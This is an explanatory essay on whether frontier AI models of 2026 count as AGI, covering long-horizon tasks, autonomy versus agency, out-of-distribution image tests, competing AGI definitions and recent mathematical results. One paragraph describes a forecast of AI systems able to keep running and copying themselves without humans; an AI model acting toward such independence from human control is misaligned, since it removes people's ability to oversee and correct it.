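# Long-horizon tasks and agency as limits of frontier AI models

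## What do AGI, long-horizon, agency and out-of-distribution mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a discussion of automated military production, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it from about 2002. People who use it still disagree about how broad, capable and independent a system must be to qualify. A lenient definition requires competence across many kinds of task, but not human-level reliability, lasting memory or independent action. Stricter definitions also require some or all of these.

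The disagreement matters more now because of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. In November 2026, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, and the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

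### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number called a weight. The network learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. A training algorithm runs the examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, to make similar mistakes less likely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) divides model development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, many of them from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Training on both pictures and text can produce a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

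Post-training then makes the base model more useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make such outputs more likely. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it depends on a program's check of the result, such as whether a sum is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Tasks whose results a program can check quickly are called verifiable tasks. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, rather than to larger models alone.

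The need for a checkable answer helps explain where models are strong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes software engineering as the exception because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. There may be no correct answer to compare a long plan with. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as another hard case, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

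The same fact makes models hard to test fairly. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its measurements, pointed out that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. To avoid overstating real-world performance at all, a test would have to be more realistic than the tasks labs train on. So the tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train for, and a high score on them is weaker evidence about performance on other work than it appears.

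### From model to agent

By itself, a model takes an input, returns an output and stops. It can take into account only what fits in its context window, the amount of text and images it can process at once. Last week's conversation, or the first hour of a job that has since filled the window, doesn't affect the output unless something puts it back.

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it takes actions with tools, sees the results and continues. The software that makes this possible is the scaffold, which gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. (Reid and colleagues keep the word "harness" for the part that runs the loop. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, "scaffold" covers both jobs.)

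Suppose a company's invoices show the wrong month, and an employee asks an agent to fix the bug. The model first outputs a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input. One test fails, in a file that formats dates. The model next outputs a command to open that file, and its text shows that the code counts months from zero. A third command corrects the line, and a fourth runs the tests again. They pass, the model outputs a closing message, and the loop ends. Nobody wrote this sequence of commands in advance, and the second command would have been different if the test had failed somewhere else.

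Reid and colleagues define an agent by the loop. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, instead defines an agent as a system with tools that allow it to take actions, and acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. The two definitions probably cover much the same systems.

A test of an agent measures the model and scaffold together. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) treat the model, prompt, tools, memory and execution framework as one system, and argue that changing the scaffold changes the capability being tested. For instance, a scaffold that saves notes to a file and reloads them later can partly make up for a limited context window. The same model may therefore score differently with different scaffolds, even though its weights have not changed.

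### Three meanings of "long"

A long-horizon task is one coherent piece of work with many steps, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Researchers do not use the phrase consistently. Peng and colleagues list five quantities it can refer to: the minimum number of actions, the number of checkable milestones, the depth of the chain of dependencies, how long the agent runs, and the amount of earlier history the model can see. Some researchers use a sixth, the time a human would take to do the work. Most confusion comes from mixing up human working time, the number of dependent steps and the agent's running time.

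Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the task. METR's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A four-hour time horizon does not mean that the model runs for four hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Counting dependent steps ranks tasks differently. Peng and colleagues compare a hundred independent renames in a codebase with a migration that changes the structure of the data, then the storage, then the interface to other programs, and then the programs that use it. The renames may be more work, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, whereas each stage of the migration builds on the last. METR makes the same distinction when it declines to count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour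 task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Neither the hours a person needs nor the number of actions an agent takes measures this kind of length. Two tasks that take a person equally long may differ greatly in how deeply their steps depend on one another. An agent can change hundreds of files with one command, or produce a long record of a short task by repeating a failed attempt. Peng and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to report both the number of separately checkable stages and the length of the longest chain of dependent stages.

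Clock time is how long the agent runs. For Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic measures the time from when Claude starts work to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may do the same work sooner, and several agents working in parallel also shorten the run. An agent that checks a mailbox every minute can run for a month without attempting anything that would take a person more than a minute. When a company announces that its model worked for thirty hours, it is reporting clock time, which doesn't show how difficult the work was.

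### Autonomy and agency

Autonomy is how far and for how long a system works without human intervention. Agency is the ability to choose and revise goals, take the initiative and judge what is worth doing without being told. An agent that works unsupervised all night on the invoice bug has considerable autonomy, but somebody else chose its goal. It would show agency if it discovered that the company will retire the invoicing program next week, decided that the bug was not worth fixing, and proposed to work on a fault that is losing orders instead. An agent could show agency with very little autonomy, for example if it had to ask permission before every command.

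*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes "agency" from "autonomy", noting that earlier writers used the words interchangeably. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, with "intention" taken loosely enough to cover machines. It treats autonomy as a design decision, graded by the role left to the user, from operator (lowest autonomy) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (highest). A developer can keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy by making it consult the user before each action. The paper's example of high autonomy with low agency is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background with a calculator as its only tool.

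*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the two as independent dimensions. In its account, a new tool adds agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish on the task at hand. These distinctions help someone decide what access to give an agent, but they leave out the part of agency most relevant to AGI. Dropping the invoice bug required a judgement about what the company needed, not an extra tool, and a system with every tool available might still fail to make that judgement.

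Other papers define these terms differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines agency as the capacity to act "without external direction or control", which is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy, and notes that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves "autonomous" for an agent over which no person or organisation retains authority, and classes the ability to run without help as mere behaviour. By that definition, the all-night agent is not autonomous, because its employer can stop it. Much of this disagreement is about words, but it makes it easy to mistake a long unattended run for proof of agency.

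### Images outside the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the range of examples it learned from and how common each kind was. An out-of-distribution image differs systematically from those examples.

Researchers call a picture of a familiar thing with one well-known feature changed a counterfactual image. An example is a photograph of a dog on a lawn, edited to give the dog a fifth leg. Ordinary photographs of dogs are common on the web and, presumably, in the training data of any large vision-language model. The grass, the fur and each separate leg in the edited photograph are still familiar, but the training data will hardly ever have contained a five-legged dog. When a model is asked how many legs the dog in the original photograph has, it can answer "four" either by counting or by relying on the association between dogs and the number four. The edited photograph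 separates the two methods, because counting gives five and the association still gives four.

Older work on image recognition distinguished two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the test contains categories that were absent from training. In a covariate shift, the categories stay the same but the images look different; formally, the distribution of images P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, does not. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai et al., 2026) argues that a test built on new categories no longer works for vision-language models, because nobody can list the categories in open-ended web data. It counts an object as out of distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture, or if its form is atypical, as with the five-legged dog.

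Whether an image is out of distribution depends on the model's training set, which outsiders cannot inspect for most leading models. Lin and colleagues note that developers generally keep these models closed or release only their weights. So a tester can show that an image is unusual, but not that the training set contained nothing like it.

What counts as unfamiliar also changes over time. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affected ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of this kind. The test adds blur, noise and similar damage to photographs from a curated collection. Models trained only on the clean photographs had never seen such damage, but models trained on unfiltered web images have seen plenty, so their better scores may reflect that exposure rather than an improved ability to handle unfamiliar images.

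Li and colleagues responded with deliberately artificial distortions, such as a photograph rebuilt as a mosaic of other photographs. They checked how strange these were against LAION, a public collection of web images. Searches of LAION easily turned up pictures like those in ImageNet-C. The new images were also further from LAION than ImageNet-C was, at about 70 against about 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections, which uses features extracted by a neural network. The researchers also treated difficulty as a sign of strangeness, reasoning that a test which models find much harder is probably further from their training data. This last check becomes circular if unfamiliarity is then used to explain why the models fail. When a training set is secret, researchers can run the first two checks only against a public stand-in such as LAION, so they may be more tempted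 to rely on difficulty.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that frontier models are general by a lenient standard but limited in long-horizon work, agency and handling out-of-distribution images. Any part of this claim could be wrong even if the others are right. Models might not meet even a lenient definition if it requires more breadth than they have. Their failures on long tasks might come only from ordinary mistakes adding up over many steps. An agent that never questions its instructions might be unable to, or its developer might have trained it not to. An image that one model misinterprets may be common in the next model's training data.

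## Do frontier models meet lenient definitions of AGI?

The most lenient definitions of AGI require only breadth, and frontier models have met them since about 2023. The strictest require a system to do most paid work better than people do, largely without supervision, and no model meets them as of late 2026. For the definitions in between, the answer depends on which tasks count and how much weight each one gets.

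### Breadth alone

The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), argued that the chatbots of that year had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. The models could discuss any topic people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, and work in dozens of languages. They could also take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought this ability especially important. Engineers build a narrow system for tasks chosen in advance, whereas a user can give a chatbot a task its designers never thought of.

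"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" acknowledges that the frontier models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. It compares them with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable by today's standards but still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Its claim is narrower than its title, covering only information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and that have "quantifiable performance". The last condition excludes much of the work that calls for judgement, at which METR found models to be weaker.

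Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He regards generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. By this standard, every current frontier model is AGI. But a system that does nearly everything badly could also qualify, which is hard to reconcile with how most people use the term. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected on these grounds in *Position* (2023), the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". They argued that a model that can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct is not yet good enough at those tasks.

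Models also pass some versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Few people now treat passing the test as proof of AGI. Morris and colleagues think the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

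*AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, set a slightly higher bar for "minimum viable AGI". The system must be able to reason about new problems, make plans, achieve goals (including intermediate goals it sets itself) and "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a human can. The author, a programmer who used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 daily, thought only the last criterion was in doubt. The post gave little evidence beyond that experience, as a commenter complained. But attempting most tasks is a low bar, and the models of late 2026 probably meet it, at least for work done on a computer.

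### An individual human as the standard

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, their standard for general intelligence requires both breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each.

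One argument that frontier models already have general intelligence relies on three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Proponents judge that frontier models have already reached the first two tiers, and they don't think a general intelligence has to reach the third, because few humans ever make such breakthroughs.

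They spend much of their argument rejecting supposed requirements for general intelligence. They argue that it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. Nor does it require a human-like brain or a capable body. Their example for the body is Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

If those tiers are enough, the models of late 2026 qualify comfortably. The case is weaker when they are compared with an individual human. Nobody can do everything, but most adults can organise a contractor to redecorate their bathroom. Benjamin Todd gave this as an example of something models still did worse than almost all humans in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), a review of the main definitions. An olympiad medal is little evidence of this ability, because an olympiad lasts only hours and doesn't require the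 contestant to follow up with other people days later.

### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the yes-or-no question with a grid. Its axes are generality (narrow or general) and performance. For levels 2 to 4, they measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a model's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

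| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
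| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | Not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. They don't require physical tasks, but they do require "metacognitive" ones, which include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They argue that a definition should concern what a system can do, whatever the mechanism, which rules out older ideas such as the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a machine that literally has a mind. They count a demonstrated ability even if nobody has deployed the system.

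Frontier models reached the "emerging" level in 2023. The September 2025 update of Morris and colleagues' paper still marks "competent" as not yet achieved, which Todd takes as evidence against AGI. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the update, although it renamed level 4, kept the chatbots of 2023 as its examples and still dates its assessment to September 2023. That assessment listed mathematics among the tasks on which models were only "emerging". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

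It is hard to settle whether the models of late 2026 are "competent", because Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark for their grid. They expected that a system would need to pass a very high percentage of a benchmark's tasks, though probably not all of them. On short, clearly specified tasks, current models probably outperform the median skilled adult more often than not. Whether they are competent overall depends on how many long or open-ended tasks are included, and on whether in-context learning counts as learning a new skill.

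Several other definitions share this uncertainty, since Morris and colleagues place them at about the same level. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In 2015, Murray Shanahan described it as a system that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million in a few months, which is a long-horizon task.

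### The Hendrycks score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses ten domains based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and underlies most modern IQ tests. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total score of 100% signifies AGI.

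| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is divided into parts; mathematics, for example, has five, worth two points each. GPT-4 earned four of those ten points: two for arithmetic, one each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus. GPT-5 earned all ten. Ten points of GPT-5's 30-point overall lead came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely as tested.

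Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. It covers tasks such as recalling the ending of a draft novel the user shared yesterday, or applying an earlier correction without a reminder. The table doesn't show some of GPT-5's other zeros. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), neither of the two for visual reasoning, and nothing on seven of the ten speed tests. Most of those seven involve images, sounds or reaction times. It got full marks for speed in reading, writing and arithmetic.

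A model can score zero and still succeed some of the time. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of questions in a test of highly specific facts, so it must have avoided hallucinating on many of the others. The scoring also involves discretion. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks without a fixed dataset, and they accept that different graders could reach different totals.

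In August 2026 the Hendrycks project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. Such a model would surely score higher than 57%. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to improve on GPT-5, especially in memory, if run as an agent with a suitable scaffold, but he "highly" doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. In October 2025 Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

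Even scoring memory in a 2026 agent would raise a problem of definition, because an agent can write notes to a file and read them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness, such as filling a very long context window because it can't store anything permanently. A strict grader might treat the notes the same way and award no points. A lenient grader might count them as memory because people also rely on written notes.

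### Equal weights and human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that giving every domain ten points is a choice. They warn that the total could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each domain along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and argues that an average is the wrong summary, since it lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

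M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another gets 50, 30 and 18 respectively. Fourati takes the average of M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the original paper gives.)

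The objection to plain averaging is a good one, but 24% is no more reliable than 57%. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces any zero score with a floor of one millionth. Without that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of 16%, and with a floor a thousand times smaller it would be about 8%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%, but there is no particular reason why percentages on two unrelated scales should agree.

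Other critics doubt that tests designed for people can measure machines. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that a machine that matches a human's test score can't necessarily do what that human can. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan sees IQ tests as snapshots of current culture. The psychologist Alison Gopnik said, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

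Mitchell's point seems the most serious for this score. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so a short test can reveal a lot about a person, but a model can get full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing each ability separately, and the uneven profile is one of their main findings. They still have to assume that the human list of abilities is right for a machine and that the abilities can be separated. Khoja and Hiscott give a reason to doubt the second assumption. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were described in text instead of shown as pictures. Poor vision can therefore lower a model's reasoning score as well, which gives vision more influence on the total than its nominal 10%.

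### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Besides breadth, this definition requires a system to work largely on its own and to do better than the people who now do the work. Morris and colleagues think it corresponds most closely to their "exceptional" level, the 99th percentile. They also object that some signs of intelligence have no clear economic value, and that a capable system might produce no economic value for legal or social reasons.

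Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 was more or less AGI, and that it met OpenAI's definition in any case. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, disagreed in her newsletter, giving running a vending machine at a profit as an example of useful cognitive work that Opus 4.5 couldn't do. Todd reads OpenAI's charter as requiring that employers would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job, and he thought models clearly didn't meet that standard.

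Claims became bolder in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI after the release of GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society notes that he gave no definition or test. The OpenAI-reported scores it lists for Astra on agent benchmarks range from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Without human scores for comparison, these figures are inconclusive, but they don't look like the results of a system that outperforms people at most work unaided. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that outside researchers attributed the model's record scores partly to heavy optimisation of prompts. If physical work counts as economically valuable, Astra is even further from meeting the charter's definition.

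Two other definitions are about as strict. Geoffrey Hinton's, as Todd quotes it, requires an AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all the cognitive things humans do. Gubrud's original definition requires systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered an odder definition, AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues, who mention this definition, point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

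### The case for yes and the case for no

Those who say yes can point to the breadth of current models and to a history of shifting standards for machine intelligence. Musser recounts that for decades, researchers responded to each advance, from chess to chatbots, by redefining what separates humans from machines. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

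The complaint that definitions of AGI have become stricter is partly right. Many people once treated the Turing test as the goal, and models have passed versions of it without settling whether they are AGI. But Gubrud's stricter definition dates from 1997 and OpenAI's from 2018, so nobody wrote them to exclude ChatGPT. If anything, definitions have become both stricter and more lenient. *AGI is Here* uses the criteria its author thinks he would have given in 2018, and it is easy to misremember a past standard as one that current models meet.

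The argument that frontier models don't meet lenient definitions of AGI rests on things that ordinary people can do and models can't. Todd lists projects that last longer than a couple of days, simple web navigation, dealing with people who are trying to cheat, learning from experience beyond the context window, and knowing how confident to be in a statement. He wrote early in 2026, and some of these gaps have probably narrowed since. Cotra's list is shorter and may stay accurate for longer. She thinks agents lag behind humans in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and that this explains why they surpass experts on one-off tasks but succeed less often on long, open-ended projects.

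Ball's side can reply that the intelligence is already there and only the right scaffold is missing. Todd answers that some of the gaps seem to be in raw skill, and that without that scaffold, nobody has AGI yet. The evidence since then is mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A missing scaffold can therefore account for a large shortfall on some tasks, but it is much less clear that it could account for weeks of missing experience.

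Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "general intelligence" includes. Cotra and Ball could agree on exactly what Claude Opus 4.5 could do and still disagree about whether it was AGI. To settle this, they would have to decide whether reliability, memory and independent action are part of general intelligence or only useful additions to it.

On reliability, Chen and his co-authors point out that humans have false memories and cognitive biases too. Making errors therefore can't by itself disqualify a system, but models may still make them more often than a competent person does. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim a week after they made it. His own 2022 definition requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

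Memory is a harder case. Some people with severe amnesia have a normal IQ, and it would be strange to deny that they are intelligent, but most of them couldn't hold an ordinary job. This suggests that lasting memory isn't necessary for intelligence but is necessary for most work, so a model without it might meet Chen and his co-authors' definition of AGI but not the one in OpenAI's charter. Hendrycks and colleagues include memory in their definition and devote two of its ten domains to it. In the comments on *AGI is Here*, one reader considered the inability to keep learning a basic limitation of how developers build these models. Another thought that agents that update their own notes and skills already had a weak form of continual learning.

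Even people who otherwise agree differ on whether AGI must be able to act independently. Johnson reports that Chen and his co-authors think greater autonomy doesn't add to a system's intelligence, though it makes responsible design more urgent. Morris and colleagues also put autonomy on a separate scale, because people might build an AGI and choose to keep it under close control. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition. Hardly any of these definitions mention agency in the fuller sense of deciding what is worth doing. The economic definitions include it indirectly, because some valuable jobs require it. Todd gives the examples of leading a company and doing novel research, and he thought models were still worse than human experts at both.

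People also use the term for different purposes. Chen and his co-authors want to know what kind of thing a language model is, so it makes sense for them to set aside speed, efficiency and profit. Todd wants the term to serve as a warning. An AI that could do almost everything a human can would be more like an expansion of the workforce than a tool, and he worries that if people call today's models AGI, they will conclude that AGI isn't important.

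Cotra would rather replace the term "AGI" with a milestone that is harder to define leniently: a population of AI systems that, with the robots, power stations and chip factories it depends on, could keep running and copying itself if every human died. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years, and she expects that many of the people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd.

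## Which text and image tasks do frontier models do well?

Frontier models do best on problems that include all the necessary information and have answers that a person or program can check. In mathematics, they now solve most such problems that experts set for them, and some that no expert had managed to solve. They are also good at answering science questions, writing code and describing ordinary photographs.

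### Mathematics problems with known answers

FrontierMath, a test run by the nonprofit Epoch AI, is a set of 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. According to its documentation, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

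The best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and most other forecasters had expected lower scores than that.

The only direct comparison with people involves an older model. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT between eight teams, made up of about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts. They had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 FrontierMath questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but not the combined score of all eight. Scores have risen so much since then that current models would very probably beat the combined score.

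*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that human contests with whole-number answers require quite different abilities from contests that require proofs, or from a mathematician's job. First Proof (2026), a nonprofit project, tests proofs directly. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems 24 hours each to solve ten research problems from different fields without human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that calls Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888. Each had solved two fewer in the previous batch, which *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) covered in June. The people who set the problems knew the solutions, but hardly any mathematician could prove seven results in so many fields in a day.

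### Problems nobody had solved

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, for points placed on a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was general-purpose and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, which he had found using Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

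The pace then increased sharply. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August, and on 21 September OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In October the company published papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching, whereas a general proof has to cover every case.

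Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Their volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

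The Riemann proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's results are less famous but are better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance.

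Hardly anyone had expected this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. In 2025, Todd himself put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Ordinary mathematicians have also started using the models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

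Despite these successes, models have solved only a small share of the open problems they were tested on. OpenAI tried about 4,000, published results on roughly 9%, and counted about 6% as fully solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found a lower rate under controlled conditions. They gave each of five AI systems 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with $300 per problem to find a proof or disproof in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. The two studies used different models and problems, so the gap between their rates is hard to interpret. Neither rate shows that models are worse than mathematicians, who hadn't solved these problems either.

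### Science questions and code

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) described GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to be informative. It also applied that description to many older mathematics and coding tests. For years, test designers had relied on easily graded text problems that experts could solve in a few hours but models couldn't. By 2026 they were running out of such problems.

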